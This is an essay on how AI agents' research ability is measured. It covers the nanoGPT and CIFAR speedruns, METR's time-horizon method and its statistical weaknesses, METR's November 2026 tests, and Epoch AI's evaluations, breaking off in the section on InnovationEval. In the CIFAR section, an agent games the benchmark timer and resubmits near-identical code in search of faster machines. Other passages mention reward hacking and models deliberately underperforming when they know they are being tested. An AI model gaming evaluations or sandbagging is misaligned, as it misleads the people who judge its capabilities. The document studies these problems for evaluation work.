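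Tom Cunningham compares this pattern to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples within reach and then stall, while people keep finding ways to climb higher. A new model can reach a little further, so it makes another burst of progress before stalling. If this is right, two agents working on a problem are less useful than two people, and an impressive result is a poor guide to what the same agent would do with another month.

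The nanoGPT history supports this argument less than it seems to. Muon arrived when training still took half an hour and much could be improved, whereas the AI systems joined after people had already made many of the large gains. The size of a speedup depends heavily on the starting point. Clark describes a test in which Anthropic's models speed up a small training program that nobody has optimised. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Equally capable agents could make unoptimised code 52 times faster and improve a world record by only 1%.

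### The 2026 CIFAR test

A 2026 test had agents attempt another speedrun, in which the goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The record was 1.98 seconds, set by Hiverge, a company whose AI system also holds one of the nanoGPT records, so AI probably contributed to it. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with no internet access and a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

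Fable 5 cut the time to 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its main idea was to train on shrunken images at first and switch to full size later. The early steps carry less information but take so much less compute that the whole run finishes sooner. People had long used this method on larger image collections, but no public CIFAR record had used it. Fable 5 found some form of it in four of its five attempts.

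Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. The testers then let them start from an older solution that takes 2.59 seconds, and both improved on it by about 23% according to the automatic timer. Most of the gain came from shortening the training schedule, which the testers had lengthened to make sure the starting code reached 94%. Both models thought of shrinking the images, but neither tried it. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed the idea but skipped it, wrongly believing that the existing solution already used something similar.

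Fable 5's result complicates the claim that agents find only shallow improvements. Fable 5 borrowed a method from a neighbouring field, as did the person who added the extra connections to nanoGPT, and the gains were about the same size. Fable 5's source was more closely related, since it took a method used on large photographs and applied it to small ones, and the idea was much less significant than inventing Muon. But it was new for this problem, and the two other models didn't find it.

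The test also shows how much work it takes to find out what an agent has really achieved. The automatic timer measured a 22% improvement for Fable 5, nearly three times the true figure. Its best attempt moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started. It also left the GPU idle for 60 untimed seconds so that it would be cooler, and therefore slightly faster, when timing began. In other attempts, Fable 5 repeatedly submitted near-identical copies of its code to try to get a faster machine. Much of this began after it had finished what it treated as the real work and the scaffold told it to keep going. The testers had to separate the real changes from the tricks by hand and run the cleaned-up solution 200 times.

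They also started the agents at the record because Fable 5 had memorised the whole Hiverge solution, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised the older one. If the agents had started from an ordinary training script, they could have produced a large speed-up mostly by writing out code they already knew.

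## The time-horizon measure: how it works and how far to trust it

METR's time horizons put different tasks on one scale of human working time, whereas a Kaggle medal rate and a speedrun record can't be compared directly. The horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and the chart of them is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR's staff trust the long-run trend much more than any single point on the chart.

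### From timed experts to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to write GPU code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The seven RE-Bench tasks also count as eight hours each.

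METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, because a few people take many times longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

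METR leaves out failed human attempts because using them properly would require many more attempts per task, METR researcher David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Many failures also had little to do with task length. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving to a task that suited them better. Still, leaving out the failures probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are, which tends to understate what agents can do. This matters most for the longest tasks, where people often fail more than half the time.

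The same failures make it unwise to compare an agent's horizon with a person's. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, but when Kwa and colleagues applied the method to them, the people's 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours.

The agents come next. METR runs each agent several times on every task (eight times in the original study) and marks each run as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, a run succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

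p = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, T50 is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of T50 and k that best fit the agent's results. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar ones, so that a dozen variations on one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

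When t equals T50, the formula gives p = 1/2. Rearranging it gives the horizon for any other success rate:

task length = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/k)

The 80% horizon is T50 × (1/4)^(1/k). Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. The 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% horizon, so 6^k = 4 and k is about 0.77. The agent's predicted success rate is then about 75% on a one-hour task and 25% on a 16-hour task. This ratio between the horizons is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

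The agent therefore succeeds at some tasks far longer than its horizon and fails at some that are far shorter. For 98% success, the same curve gives a task length of about a minute and a half. That figure is unreliable because METR has too few tasks to check the curve at such high success rates. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

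The formula describes how often agents fail but doesn't explain why. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from the curve alone whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works through a task.

### What a four-hour horizon means

The four hours are a person's working time. Agents usually need much less, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would build up in stages, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Many small jobs don't add up to a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR has in mind long tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

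The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real jobs from one of METR's codebases. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and agents running on 2024 models failed in all 30 attempts. Overall, the agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

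If those ratios held generally, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well. METR tried only a handful of jobs, so the range is rough. But a safety researcher deciding what to hand over from her own project should compare the agent with a capable newcomer to the code rather than with herself.

An agent with a 50% success rate might also have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the rest. Actual results fall between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 models, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases,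 compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeating a failed task therefore helps less than one would expect from the 50% figure, even when a program can pick out the successful attempt.

Kwa also warns against assuming that people can delegate everything shorter than the horizon. Some work is only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because a better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

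The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. Even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict success. OpenAI tested models on freelance jobs and found no link between their success rate and a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

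### From two seconds to sixteen hours

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By March 2025, when METR first published its results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and found a nearly straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated that, if this continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

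The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth rate barely changes. Halving every horizon would delay a forecast by one doubling, or about seven months. An error in the growth rate matters far more. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, a doubling time twice as long would delay the one-month horizon by 4.8 years.

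METR released a second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also repaired or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The new horizons mostly fell within the old intervals:

| Model | Original horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1 horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
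|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Estimated time horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold in a year, compared with about 3.4 times for the original seven-month trend. Part of this apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. METR thinks the new collection is better but acknowledges that the two versions measure slightly different things.

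METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the larger collection and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. That month, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 and a half hours, which it later corrected to 12. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

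In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks and has stopped giving precise figures beyond that point. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take a person a full working day, but it is not a reliable guide to how much longer a task the model could manage.

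Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would be free for a month of such work. In November 2026, METR published results from a new test set that includes week-long tasks.

### Wide intervals and a mistake in the curve

METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and runs thousands of times, fitting the curve to each new sample, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore shows how much a horizon might have changed if METR had collected other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for the possibility that the tasks as a whole differ from real work.

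METR's staff have repeatedly asked people to take the intervals seriously. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models face the same tasks, but Kwa still thinks a 10% or 20% lead means little. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

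The intervals are wide for the best models because those models fail too few tasks for METR to tell where their ability ends. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends largely on the curve's shape, and a small error in the shape can move that point a lot.

METR found such an error in March 2026. Its software used regularisation, a common statistical technique, which in this case penalised steep curves and made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model does well on nearly all the tasks, so a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

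Even with the corrected curve, better performance can lower a model's score, as METR described later that month. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve flattens to fit those failures. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Several other reasonable curves that METR tried reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is still well inside the published intervals.

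Errors in the task lengths may matter as much. METR estimated that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction plausible. Leaving out the human failures has the opposite effect, because it makes hard tasks look too short and so lowers the horizons. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

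The 80% horizon is even less certain, though it is often more useful to someone deciding what to delegate. METR reads it off a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks can affect it. Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. He estimates 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15.

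Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects those differences, since METR fits it to every task, easy or hard. A statistician who works with METR added that Moss had probably mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The statistician calculated 80% horizons for recent models that were about twice as long as METR's. A disagreement this large makes the 80% figures too uncertain for deciding which tasks to hand over.

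### Few tasks, and tasks that developers train for

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, points out that the best models' horizons had stayed between one and four hours all year, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons, in which case the low horizon would partly reflect a gap in one subject.

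The post also questions whether the exponential trend comes from METR's choice of curve. METR employees and other commenters answered this objection well. One commenter estimated the success rate at each task length without assuming a shape for the curve and got a similar trend, with somewhat wider uncertainty intervals. The objection about the small number of tasks is harder to dismiss, and Kwa put it near the top of his list of limitations.

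The topics of METR's tasks are public, and many involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even without intending to. Kwa largely accepts this. Developers can train on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating their models, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which he says is hard.

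In partial defence, Rein said on AXRP that METR cares about these fields because some of the dangers it studies depend on them. He also expects the companies' training methods, if they are general, to work in other fields once developers make the effort. That is a reason to expect later progress in those fields, but it doesn't make today's horizon a good guide to work that nobody has trained models to do.

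METR has tested one version of this worry by recalculating the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total and include the RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.6 passes so reliably. This changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is especially good at tasks where it can keep improving a score. Even if that is right, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the headline figure.

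### Messier work

Real research is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and an automatic score. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that might make work harder for agents, such as unclear feedback, a limited resource, or a mistake that can't be undone. They then counted how many of these features each task had. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points.

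The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is messier than anything they tested. A horizon of eight hours on these tasks is therefore little evidence that an agent could do eight hours of work on a paper. In a follow-up study, METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

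Agents improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that agents may lag on messy work without being permanently unable to do it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because even the messier tasks were tidy compared with a real research project.

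### Whether every doubling is the same size

Each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step on METR's chart, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises about as steadily as METR assumes outside that range. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

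METR's recordings of people at work suggest one possible reason. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead makes a task take longer for people without making it much harder for an agent.

Nguyen and Fithian's version predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's, but most of the improvement is for GPT-4 and similar models, whose horizons fall in the flat stretch. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the plot matched METR's chart almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where a horizon in minutes is misleading.

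Converting scores into time horizons also makes small differences look large. A commenter on shash42's post noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks overall and o3 scored 66%, yet METR gave Opus 4.5 about three times the horizon. A model with three times the horizon isn't necessarily three times as capable. But the conversion isn't arbitrary, because METR based it on how long the tasks take people, and task length matters to a company that wants to hand over longer jobs.

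Forecasts are less well supported than the trend so far. Moss fitted four patterns of growth to METR's data and found that they described the past equally well. Steady exponential growth would put the one-month horizon around September 2028, while one form of accelerating growth would put it around November 2027. Kwa suggested that METR's older results, which go back to 2019, would favour the steadier patterns, but the fits barely changed when Moss added them. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might flatten out again, or rise more steeply, among tasks longer than METR has tried.

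A very long horizon may not have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa says a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. He says neither reading is the right one, because METR has no tasks in which an agent works with a person over time.

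## METR's November 2026 tests of week-long tasks and of judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new collection of tasks. Some would take a person a week, and others call for judgement that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers only publicly available models, so the results leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had looked at AI's effect inside one company.

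### A horizon of about a working week

The best models could already complete nearly all the tasks in the earlier set, and the new collection adds much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

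METR usually reports the 50% horizon as its headline figure. If the working week refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that (a typical ratio in METR's earlier data), METR's curve predicts success on about 96% of one-hour tasks, 80% of eight-hour tasks and a little over a fifth of month-long tasks. Such a model would be very useful to a research engineer, but she would still have to check its work on day-long tasks.

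A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with nearly sevenfold under METR's January estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months. Progress may have sped up, but METR also changed the tasks, and its previous change of tasks also steepened the trend.

The new figures fit the old ones fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or just under eleven months at the new rate. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026.

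Even people who follow these measurements closely expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her forecast was for METR's old tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, is at the top of her range with more than a month of the year left.

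At the new rate, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the range that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. This assumes METR knows how long the longest tasks take people.

### Long tasks that few people have timed

According to Faisal, most of the human completion times in METR's new task collection are estimates. METR already relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks in the old collection. At METR's rates, three human attempts at each of 30 forty-hour tasks would cost at least $180,000, and more if people often failed and METR needed further attempts.

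The results also go out of date quickly. If the longest tasks in a new collection take four times as long as the best model's horizon, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach the length of those tasks in about seven months. A tester could spend much of that time finding experts who are free for a week and waiting for them to finish.

ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's horizons in late November to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

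An error that grows with the length of the task is worse, because it changes the trend. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks but thinks that a 20-hour task takes 40 hours. Models that have improved from one hour to 20 will appear to have reached 40, which adds a doubling to the record. A true doubling time of 4.4 months would then look like 3.6 months, and correcting the error would remove the apparent acceleration since January.

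The chart could also understate how fast the models are improving. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would take an ordinary expert longer than the chart suggests.

Running the models also takes a lot of work. For the old collection, METR first adjusted the scaffold on a separate, smaller set of tasks, to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then gave each model six attempts at every task. Programs and people searched the runs for reward hacking, and several reviewers checked any suspicious ones. The whole process usually took at least one or two weeks, and METR had no horizon for some well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

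A model might also do badly on purpose, and more attempts or better data on how long people take would not fix this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the previous winter says that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and that capable ones may hold back on some tests. By then, METR had improved the automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a forum post that thanks Kinniment for her comments, proposes recording several features of each task instead of relying on human time alone. Human time probably doesn't explain enough of why some tasks are harder than others, and it is getting harder to measure. A useful feature should be measurable and easy to interpret, with a trend that is stable over time, and the features together should explain the differences in difficulty.

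The post's main suggestion is to measure a task by the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete it. If an expert spends 20 hours on a task at $100 an hour and uses $300 worth of AI, the task costs $2,300. Testers could measure this without asking anyone to work for a month without AI. The drawback is that the cost falls as AI improves. A task that costs $2,300 this year might cost $400 next year even though the task itself is no easier, so testers would have to record which models the expert used, or keep using the same ones.

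### Designing tests for METR

METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI that its researchers could use, and METR staff scored the designs. This task is closer to the start of the research cycle than anything in RE-Bench. It also directly tests the ability to do safety research, since METR's work is to find out what AI systems can do and whether they are dangerous.

Suppose METR wants to test whether agents notice when a surprising result comes from a bug. The test's designer has to plant bugs that a competent researcher would find, but not at a glance. She has to decide what counts as noticing and make sure an agent can't pass by reporting every oddity it sees. She also has to know what METR would do differently if the agents passed. Many design mistakes show up only when someone runs the test, as when usernames turned out to give away the answers in one MLE-bench contest.

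METR employees did not consider any AI-written design useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that METR now considers newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These findings seem to conflict, and Faisal's article repeats both under a summary that no model cleared the bar.

The most likely explanation is that the bar measures a design's general quality, and METR needs more than that to use one. For example, a design could be clear and sensible but test something METR already knows. If so, models have improved a lot in a year but can't yet take over this job from METR's staff. The lack of any useful design matters more than the improved grade for anyone hoping to hand the design of safety research over to models today.

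The result might partly reflect how little the models knew about METR. Its employees know which questions their colleagues are arguing about, which tests have already failed and what the organisation can afford to run. A capable outsider might also propose many evaluations that METR would never use. The best comparison would be with proposals from experienced researchers who had just joined METR, scored by staff who didn't know which proposals came from a model.

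### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can show whether such an argument is good, so METR presumably graded the models by how well their scores matched the judgement of people it trusts. Philosophy resembles the conceptual part of alignment research, which Carlsmith considers the hardest part to check.

The two tests bear on Leike's hope that agents can make up for poor taste with quantity, which only works if picking out the good attempts takes little work. If one AI-written evaluation in fifty were useful, and an employee needed half an hour to judge each, judging all fifty would take her 25 hours, and she might do better to design one herself. A model that judged evaluations well could save her most of that time, even if it designed them badly, but the philosophy result gives some reason to doubt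 that today's models are good enough judges.

It is only weak evidence about how well models judge experiments, though. A model may be poor at weighing a philosophical argument and still be good at spotting a missing control or a result that depends on one lucky run. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks, and none of the accounts of them describes a test of whether models can spot such flaws.

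It is even harder to say how fast models are improving at this work. They moved from clearly below a bar to borderline above it in a year, which is real progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. The next step, from borderline to reliably useful, could take a few months or much longer. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

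### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on a wider range of its own work. In October 2026, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

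Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, but no model reliably met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own work. The best models did well on coding, data analysis and other well-defined tasks, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret the results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too few to show small differences between models, but Epoch AI's main finding matches METR's, even though the judges and the work were different. Epoch AI also gave its models the background a new employee would get, so a lack of context is a less convincing explanation for their failures. However, the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, whereas a new employee would show a draft to a colleague, hear that the main chart was misleading, and fix it.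 The result shows that these models can't yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but it provides little evidence about how much time they could save someone who reviews their drafts.

A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. Epoch AI also tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires many connected decisions over a long stretch of play. At the basic difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs, six months after the best models had struggled to win at all. This shows that models can now keep going through long tasks. But at the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of its runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

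### Much shorter horizons inside AI companies

Two days before METR's post, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high. The 80% horizon for real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

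Those extrapolations agree with METR's new results. If the 50% horizon is a working week, an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours is about what the earlier data would suggest. So the dispute is more about how well METR's tasks represent the work inside these companies than about whether someone has extrapolated METR's trend too far.

METR's times are for people who are new to the code, which may explain part of the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced employees would need, that difference alone could shrink OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to between about two- and seven-fold. Messier instructions and stricter standards could account for much of the rest.

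Employees' familiarity with the code can't so easily explain why the gap is growing. If employees are always ten times faster than newcomers, both horizons should still double at the same rate. Yet Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hold the internal figure down. But we would also expect slower internal growth if training on verifiable tasks were raising METR's numbers faster than it improves the models at everyday research.

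## Can an agent invent a new training method? Epoch AI's test

When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the best ones fell short at designing informative experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that depends heavily on that skill. An agent must invent a new way of post-training a language model, and Epoch AI then compares the result with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that the agent has never seen.

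This design doesn't require expert graders. The agent must decide what to try, as in open-ended research, but a program can score the outcome because a better training method produces a model that answers more questions correctly. Epoch AI also knows the problem can be solved, because people have already solved it.

### What the agents would have had to invent

The human method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It improves on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning.

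When a small model learns to solve programming problems with GRPO, it writes several answers to each problem, automated tests score them, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the passing answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the failing ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so when one bad line makes a program fail, training also makes its good lines less likely. If all eight answers fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

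But a failed program often produces an error message as well as a failing score, such as a division by zero on line 73. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to train on that message:

1. The model answers a problem, and a program tests the answer and returns any error message.
2. The same model then gets the problem again, together with the error message and, if another of its attempts passed, that correct solution.
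3. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software calculates how probable each token of the old answer is now that the model has the extra information.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the better-informed ones.

The push on each token is:

push = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one of the paper's examples, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its code included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The token probabilities then changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range. If the token that adds 1 there had a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.05 after it, the push would be about −2.9. Tokens whose probability hardly changed would get a push close to zero.

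Distillation trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. The teacher is normally a stronger model, but in SDPO it is the same model with hints. Researchers already used distillation and knew that models can often correct a mistake when they see the error message. Hübotter and colleagues added the idea of using one model as both teacher and student, and of re-marking the old answer token by token. An agent that knew the field could in principle have combined these ideas.

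On 131 programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got 27.9% right before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. Its advantage was less consistent on science questions and tool use, where it beat the standard GRPO set-up in seven of ten comparisons after five hours of training. Those tasks had no error messages, and the only hints were the model's own correct answers.

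### Scores without the paper

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and a strong existing method to beat. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the paper. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Each of Hübotter and colleagues' runs on the science questions took about six hours on four GPUs, so 3,000 GPU-hours would cover about 125 runs of that size.

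Of the two agents, only Sol improved on the existing method, apparently by copying earlier techniques. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and someone using the existing method could have used the extra time to train for longer. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, according to Owen's longer report for Epoch AI.

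SDPO scored 7.6 percentage points higher than GRPO on the programming problems. If the gap in Epoch AI's test was similar, 35% of it is 2.7 points, 15% is 1.1 points and 2% is 0.15 points. Hübotter and colleagues scored four answers to each of the 131 problems, or 524 answers, so one extra correct answer would add 0.19 points, more than Fable 5's estimated gain of 0.15 points.

### How a useless method can get a good score

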